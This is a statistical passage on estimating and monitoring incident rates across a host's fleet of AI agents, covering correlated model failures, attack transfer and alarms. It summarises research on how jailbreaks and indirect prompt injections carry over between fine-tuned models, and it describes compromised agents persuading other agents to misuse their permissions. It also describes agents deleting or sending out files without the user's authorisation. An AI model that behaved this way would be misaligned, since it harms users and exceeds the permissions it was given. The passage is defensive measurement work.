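Separating passwords and tools may not be enough if agents can message each other, because a compromised agent can persuade another to misuse its own permissions. In one example, each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and 0.4 through persuasion. The branching ratio is therefore 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet even though neither route could sustain one alone. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to misbehave can spread the problem by both routes.

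Using different base models doesn't remove every common factor either. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents with no shared model can still go wrong together if they follow each other more closely in bad conditions, though they say no experiment has tested this yet.

They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the fleet-wide risk, so companies and regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. They also advise operators to record which models, tools and credentials each agent shares, and to revalidate the whole fleet when a shared model changes.

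There is a strong case for limiting dependence, but the argument against relying on detection comes partly from the model's assumptions. In the model, detection acts only after irreversible harm is done, so a check that blocks a deletion before it happens would count as prevention. If a host can withdraw a faulty update within hours, detection also reduces the number of incidents that follow. The exact threshold in the contagion result depends on the assumption that agents are connected at random.

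### Do related models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a developer added 6.6. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they shared neither.

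Using models from several providers may therefore help less than a host would hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. With a correlation that high, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

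In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They studied the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. This unexplained part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of similar models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no detectable difference to how alike they were.

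Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for every model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, allowing for each question's difficulty. The correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But the analysis infers difficulty from the models' answers, so a weakness they all share looks like a hard question. The correlation seemed to disappear when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, and it returned as they added models from other developers.

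Research on attacks comes closer to the case of many models fine-tuned from one base. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed attacks on each of eight models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of that model. On average, a standard attack succeeded against the fine-tuned versions 9% to 40% of the time, and an attack designed to transfer succeeded 63% to 89% of the time.

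Other experiments found much less transfer. In *Snare* (2026), attacks developed on base models never worked on versions adapted with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. However, the paper proposes a defence against such attacks, so its adapted models may not be typical. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that one kind of attack transferred poorly within a model family but well between models fine-tuned on the same data. Deployments may therefore share faults because they were fine-tuned on the same popular dataset, which a list of their base models would not show.

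A public competition produced evidence both for and against models sharing weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. But the organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded against an open Qwen model and failed against all the closed models.

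Fine-tuned models differ widely in safety, as the benchmarks discussed earlier showed, but they aren't necessarily independent. A shared fault could double the incident rates of two deployments in the same month, even if one starts at 2 per 100,000 sessions and the other at 200.

None of these figures can be used to estimate $c$, because they measure whether models fail on the same input, while $c$ measures whether incident rates rise in the same month. Two agents may mishandle the same rare kind of file, but if their users open such files on different days, the incidents occur separately. The experiments can help a host judge how many deployments a shared event might reach, but not how often such an event will happen.

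### Estimating the common factor

One round of tests is not enough to estimate $c$, however many deployments it includes, because $F$ has the same value for all of them that month. A measured fleet rate of 4.7 per 100,000 could be the long-run average, or it could come from a bad month, with $F$ at 1.5, in a fleet that averages 3.1. Even perfect tests of all 5,550 deployments could not distinguish the two. The base-model effects in a hierarchical model don't help either, because they describe lasting differences between models, not changes over time.

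The host needs repeated measurements. If it has complete incident counts for several months, adjusted to the same amount of traffic, with mean $\bar T$ and variance $s^2$, it can estimate

$$\hat c^2 = \frac{s^2 - \bar T}{\bar T^2}$$

Twelve monthly totals with a mean of 4,700 and a standard deviation of 1,000 give a $c$ of about 0.21. If the months are independent and their totals roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for $c$ is about 0.15 to 0.36. If each monthly figure is an estimate from a fresh sample of 200 deployments, the host has to subtract the sampling variance, $814^2$, instead of $\bar T$, which lowers the estimate of $c$ to about 0.12.

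Data from different months are often not independent. If a fault lasts as long as a model version, a year with four versions provides closer to four independent observations than twelve. A change in measurement, such as a jump in the probability that an incident is reported, can also look like a common factor.

Past updates give more direct evidence about one shared cause, because the host can measure the same deployments just before and just after each update. If five updates multiplied the fleet's rate by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6, the standard deviation of those multipliers is about 0.31. Releasing updates in stages makes the comparison more reliable, because the deployments still on the old version show whether something else changed at the same time. But OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT traffic showed that rates also change between updates.

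Neither record is much help in estimating how often rare disasters happen. By the rule of three, 36 months without a fleet-wide failure show only that the chance of one is below about 8% a month, so there could still be roughly one a year. Nagaraj and Lee note that a fleet may have had only one such event, or none. They add that fleet totals alone can't show whether agents failed because of a shared cause, passed a problem to each other, or reacted to each other's behaviour. An operator would have to vary the system deliberately to tell these apart, for example by changing which agents can exchange messages.

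### Stress scenarios

When the record is this thin, Nagaraj and Lee recommend using expert estimates and assumed stress conditions, then checking how much the result depends on them. A *stress scenario* specifies a shared event and calculates what it would do to the fleet. If the exposed deployments normally cause a share $a$ of the fleet's incidents, and the event multiplies their rates by $k$ for a fraction $d$ of a month, the number of extra incidents is

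$$T \times a \times (k-1) \times d$$

The scenarios below are invented, like the fleet. They assume that the deployments on one base model cause 60% of its incidents.

| Scenario | Share of usual incidents exposed | Rates multiplied by | Days | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to that base model | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2,500 |
| Same update, limited to a tenth of its deployments | 6% | 10 | 3 | 250 |
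| Host's safety filter fails | 100% | 4 | 2 | 940 |
| Tampered software package | 20% | 50 | 6 | 9,200 |
| Attack on that base model's fine-tunes | 5% to 53% | 20 | 30 | 4,800 to 47,700 |

The range in the last row comes from applying two averages from Tan and colleagues' experiments to the base model's 60% share. The low end uses 9%, the lowest average for the standard attack, and the high end uses 89%, the highest average for the attack designed to transfer. The number of extra incidents differs tenfold between the two, so it would be useful to test how well attacks transfer within the host's own fleet.

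Experts can assign rough probabilities to the scenarios. If they put the chance of the largest attack at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a month, the attack adds between 48 and 477 incidents to the expected monthly total. A host planning for its average workload could almost ignore that increase, but an insurer could not, because the month of the attack would have about 52,000 incidents, eleven times the usual number.

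The host can also work backwards from the largest number of incidents it could handle. If its limit is 20,000 a month, a faulty update to the main base model would have to multiply incident rates by about 6.4 for the whole month to exceed it. If the host withdrew the update within three days, the multiplier would have to be about 55.

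## Combining the evidence and keeping the estimate current

The host's test of 200 deployments puts the fleet total between 3,100 and 6,300 incidents a month, but the test takes 1.44 million sessions and its result soon goes out of date. Incident reports arrive every month and take almost no effort to collect, but they leave out most incidents. The table compares all four sources of evidence.

| Source | Needs | Estimates | Main bias | How the bias shows | Adds |
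|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a sample | A list of deployments, access to them, a reliable judge | Incident rate and fleet total | Operators refuse, or test sessions differ from real use | Refusers differ from participants in recorded features, or test results differ from real traffic | A direct measurement for checking the others |
| Hierarchical model | Test results and the recorded features of every deployment | Rate of each untested deployment | Untested deployments differ from tested ones | Poor predictions for deployments left out of the fit | Estimates for deployments that nobody tested |
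| Incident reports | A reporting channel and session counts | Incident rate times reporting probability | Reporting varies between operators and over time | Reports jump while test results stay the same | Unexpected kinds of failure and early signs of change |
| Expert judgement | Several experts with different evidence | Quantities without data | Overconfidence and shared sources | Experts' ranges miss the truth on test questions | Starting values for whatever the data can't identify |

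### Calibrating the reports with a test

The test and the reports both depend on the fleet total, $T$, so a single model can use both:

$$\hat T \sim \text{Normal}(T,\ 814^2), \qquad R \sim \text{Poisson}(qT), \qquad q \sim \text{Beta}(4, 70)$$

Here $\hat T$ is the estimate from the test, $R$ is the number of reports, and $q$ is the reporting probability, whose prior the host fitted earlier to one expert's answer. The software looks for values of $T$ and $q$ that fit all three parts. A fuller version would replace the first part with the hierarchical model, so that each group's reports also informed that group's rates.

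We can use the test to separate $T$ from $q$, which we can't do with the reports alone. If the fleet had 6,300 incidents ($T$), the 235 reports imply a reporting probability ($q$) of 3.7%, and if it had 3,100, they imply 7.6%. Chance variation in the reports makes this range slightly wider. The estimates of 2% and 12% from two of the three experts in the earlier example now look wrong.

The reports improve the estimate of the total much less. Adding them and the expert's prior lowers its standard error only from 814 to about 770. Without the test, the reports and that expert's 80% range of 2.3% to 9% would have given a range of 2,600 to 10,200 incidents.

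*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which corrects tuberculosis figures in Brazil, uses simulations to show the risk of putting a feature in the wrong part of an under-reporting model. An operator's size, for example, could affect how often incidents happen or how often the operator reports them.

Testing can separate these two effects. Dividing each group's number of reports by the range of incident counts estimated from the test gives a reporting probability of 6% to 26% in group A and 1.3% to 4.9% in group C. Small operators are therefore less likely to report an incident, which the host could not have learned from the reports alone.

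English health researchers did this on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ordinary testing produced huge numbers of results, but mostly from people with symptoms or a high risk of infection. A smaller survey called REACT tested people at random. In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) used the survey to estimate, for each of nine regions, how much more likely infected people were than others to get an ordinary test. They then used these estimates to correct the ordinary results for smaller areas within each region. The corrected local figures agreed with the survey's and had narrower intervals. A host could similarly measure the reporting probability in each group and apply it to smaller segments, such as law firms in group C, if it had reason to think they report like the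 rest of the group.

Suppose reports rise to 350 the following month, far more than chance would explain. Either incidents have risen by about half, or the reporting probability has risen to about 7.4%. To find out which, the host can re-test the same 200 deployments with half as many sessions as in the first test. It should find about 39 incidents if only reporting has changed, and 58 or 59 if incidents have risen by half. Chance would still lead the host to the wrong conclusion about one time in eight, or one time in 14 if it ran as many sessions as in the first test.

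### When the sources disagree

In the earlier capture-recapture example, serious incidents were more likely to appear on both of the host's lists. This halved the estimate to 2,350 (standard error 175). The test gave 4,700 (standard error 814). Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two estimates about once in 200 times.

The usual way to average two estimates is to weight each by its precision. Here that gives about 2,450 incidents, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,100 to 2,800. The interval excludes the true total of 4,700, because the more precise estimate is the biased one.

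Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, argue that analysts should find, measure and resolve conflicts between sources of evidence before drawing conclusions. One established check is node-splitting, in which the analyst estimates a shared quantity twice, once from one source and once from everything else, and calculates how surprising the difference is. The check detects a disagreement but does not identify which source is wrong. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) applied it to estimates of HIV prevalence and influenza severity.

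To find the cause, the host should start with definitions and periods, because these are easy to check and can produce very large gaps. Operators might not report a deleted file if they restored it from a backup, while the judge counts it. The host might also have filed reports by the date they arrived rather than the date of the incident.

Reports can cover copies of a model that customers run on their own hardware, but the host's sampling frame contains only deployments on its own servers.

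The host should look for bias within each source only after that. In this example, estimating serious and other incidents separately raises the capture-recapture total to 4,700 and resolves the conflict. If the host finds no explanation, it should publish both ranges instead of an average.

Agreement between sources can also mislead. If the host uses the same judge for its test and its monitoring software, both will miss the same kinds of incident.

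### Bounds that assume little

An analyst who distrusts every estimate of the reporting probability can still calculate the range of incident rates consistent with the data. Economists call this *partial identification*. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied it to Illinois, which had tested about 0.5% of its people by 6 April 2020. Without assumptions about the other 99.5%, anywhere from none to all of them could have been infected, so the range was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, which was plausible because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or a known contact. They also assumed that positive results were always right and that 10% to 40% of people with negative results were infected. Together, these assumptions narrowed the range to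 between 0.1% and 51.7%.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose similar bounds for AI incidents. To test whether failures more often lead to harm when a system acts with less human oversight, they suggest comparing incident records from more and less automated systems. Incident databases over-represent highly visible events, so the comparison can only place the true difference within an interval, which widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. They do not calculate an interval, but the invented fleet can illustrate one.

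Group A produces 0.2 reports per 100,000 sessions and group C produces 0.4. If the reporting probability in each group could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, group C's incident rate could be anything from 0.4 to 10 times group A's, so the host could not tell which group was worse. If the host also assumes that small operators report no more readily than large ones, the ratio must be at least 2 (the true ratio is 10), so group C is worse.

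That last assumption specifies only a direction, but it is enough to determine which group is worse. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) likewise found that assuming only the direction of selective testing made the COVID-19 bounds much more informative. Early in the pandemic, the bounds were narrow enough to rule out a fatality rate like that of flu.

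The same approach works for use the host can't see. Suppose customers run 10 to 30 million sessions a month on copies outside the host's servers. If the incident rate there is no higher than group C's 20 per 100,000, those sessions add between 0 and 6,000 incidents to the 4,700. They could more than double the total, so the host has good reason to seek access to a few of the copies.

### Updating the estimate

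An estimate that is accurate one month can be wrong the next. In *CENTRY* (2026), Banerjee and Raju argue that an AI system's risk changes with its data, model and surroundings. They propose software that would continually infer the current risk from the system's behaviour. The proposal is mostly theoretical, but a host can start with simpler updates.

When only the pattern of use changes, the host needs no new tests. If 5 million monthly sessions move from group A to group C while the fleet's total stays the same, the expected number of incidents changes by

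$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{20-2}{100{,}000} = 900$$

This raises the fleet total from 4,700 to 5,600, although no deployment has become more dangerous. The host can make this correction every month from its billing records. It can also add new deployments to the list as they appear and use the hierarchical model to estimate their rates until it tests some of them.

The host needs to re-test because incident rates can change. It should fix the schedule in advance and choose the deployments at random. Testing only after complaints would favor bad months and bad deployments, making the estimates too high. REACT's researchers tested at random from May 2020 to March 2022, with 2.5 million samples over 19 rounds, according to *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data*.

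Re-testing the same deployments measures change more precisely than drawing a new sample, because lasting differences between deployments cancel out. If rates are stable, the standard error of the change between two months is about 830 incidents with the same 200 deployments and 1,150 with a new sample. But a fixed panel leaves out new deployments, and its operators may become more careful because they expect a test. The host could therefore replace a quarter of the panel at random each month.

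### How much weight to give old tests

After an update to a base model, the old test results are still informative, but less so. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they borrow data from an earlier clinical trial. One solution is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1. As *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains, this is like adding a fraction $a_0$ of the earlier trial's patients to the new one.

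For $x$ incidents in $n$ sessions, raising the Poisson likelihood used earlier to the power $a_0$ gives

$$\left(r^{x} e^{-nr}\right)^{a_0} = r^{a_0 x}\, e^{-a_0 n r}$$

At half weight, group A's 10 incidents in 500,000 sessions count as 5 in 250,000. The rate is still 2 per 100,000, but new data can change it more. If the next test finds 16 incidents in 500,000 sessions, the combined estimate is 21 in 750,000, or 2.8 per 100,000. It would have been 2.6 with full weight on the old test and 3.2 with no weight on it.

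The main criticism of the method is that $a_0$ is hard to choose. The host can base its choice on how much past updates changed the incident rate. If the changes had a relative standard deviation of $c$, a reasonable weight is

$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + xc^2}$$

This follows from adding the uncertainty about the update, $c^2$, to the relative variance of a Poisson count, $1/x$. The five past updates in the previous section had a $c$ of about 0.31, which gives each incident a weight of 0.51 when there are 10 incidents and 0.12 when there are 78, the total in the fleet's test. Each incident gets less weight in a larger test because a larger test doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the update.

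### Alarms that allow for repeated checking

A host that checks its incident count every week and reacts to any result beyond the usual 5% significance threshold will eventually react to chance variation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard test after every new observation on data where nothing had changed, and the test gave a false alarm in 75% of runs.

An *anytime-valid* alarm avoids this, as the sequential test on the vaccine reports did. Suppose the host spreads its monthly test over the weeks and expects to find $\mu = 18$ incidents a week. It starts with a score of 1. After a week with $x$ incidents, it multiplies the score by

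$$\frac{P(x \mid 1.5\mu)}{P(x \mid \mu)} = 1.5^{x}\, e^{-0.5\mu}$$

Each week, the score is multiplied by how many times more likely that week's count would be if incident rates had risen by half than if they had stayed the same. If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, so the score isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A week with 27 incidents multiplies the score by about 7, so two such weeks in a row take it from 1 to about 49, which is above the alarm threshold of 20.

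An ordinary week with 18 incidents multiplies the score by about 0.18, so a long quiet period would leave it near zero and delay the alarm. The host could reset the score to 1 every month, but the 5% limit would then apply to each month separately.

The guarantee also depends on $\mu$ being right. The estimate of 18 comes from only 78 incidents, and if the true mean were 20, the factor would average 2.7 instead of 1. Setting $\mu$ at about 22, near the top of its 95% interval, would be safer but would delay detection of a real increase.

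Real data can break the method's assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such an alarm to control software that corrects forecasts of quantities such as weather and road traffic. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data, it went off in all 135 runs, and the software's response sometimes made its errors much worse. Incident counts could cause a similar problem, because a fault that lasts several weeks makes the counts in neighbouring weeks similar. Before relying on an alarm, the host should run it on past data from stable periods and count how often it goes off.

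An alarm can also reflect a change in measurement. When US researchers began weekly checks of vaccine safety, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been changing, most likely because data collection had improved.

When a host's measured incident rate changes, a likely cause is an update to the judge. To check for this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the fleet can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. This check identified an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. If the main alarm and the fixed examples both signal a change at about the same time, Li attributes it to the judge, since the judge's scores can no longer be trusted.

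### An assurance statement

After all this work, the host can publish an assurance statement, which sets out what it believes about the fleet and when that belief expires. For the invented fleet, it might read:

> Models and agents on the host's servers caused an estimated 4,700 incidents from 1 to 30 November 2026, with a 95% interval of 3,100 to 6,300. An incident is a model or agent deleting a file, or sending it outside the company, without the user's authorisation. The estimate covers all 100 million sessions on those servers and excludes copies that customers run on their own hardware. The host tested 200 of its 5,550 deployments, and those 200 handle 65% of the sessions. The main assumptions are that test sessions resembled real use and that the host's reviewers found every incident in them. If they missed a fifth, the interval would be about 3,900 to 7,900. This statement lapses on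 28 February 2027, or earlier if the host updates a base model that handles more than 10% of sessions. It does not predict the effect of a fault that many deployments share.

The line about missed incidents matters as much as the interval, because the interval covers only sampling error. With that line, a reader who doubts the reviewers can see how much missed incidents would change the estimate.

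Such a statement can form part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957.

Suppose the host's safety case includes the claim that the fleet causes no more than 7,000 of these incidents a month. The interval in the statement ends at 6,300, which supports the claim only if the reviewers missed few incidents. If they missed a fifth, the upper end would rise to 7,900, above the limit. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about the reviewers, such as how many planted incidents they found. It also needs a separate argument for why 7,000 incidents a month would be acceptable, because an estimate of the rate can't show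 that.

The safety case also has to stay true after publication. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, requires *safety performance indicators*. These are measurements that reveal possible violations of a safety claim during operation. The host could use its weekly alarm as one of these indicators and reopen the safety case whenever the alarm goes off.

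AI developers are still working out how to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Habli and colleagues note little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, a risk that a review highlighted after a British military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. An expiry condition offers some protection against this because it obliges the host to retest or withdraw its claim.
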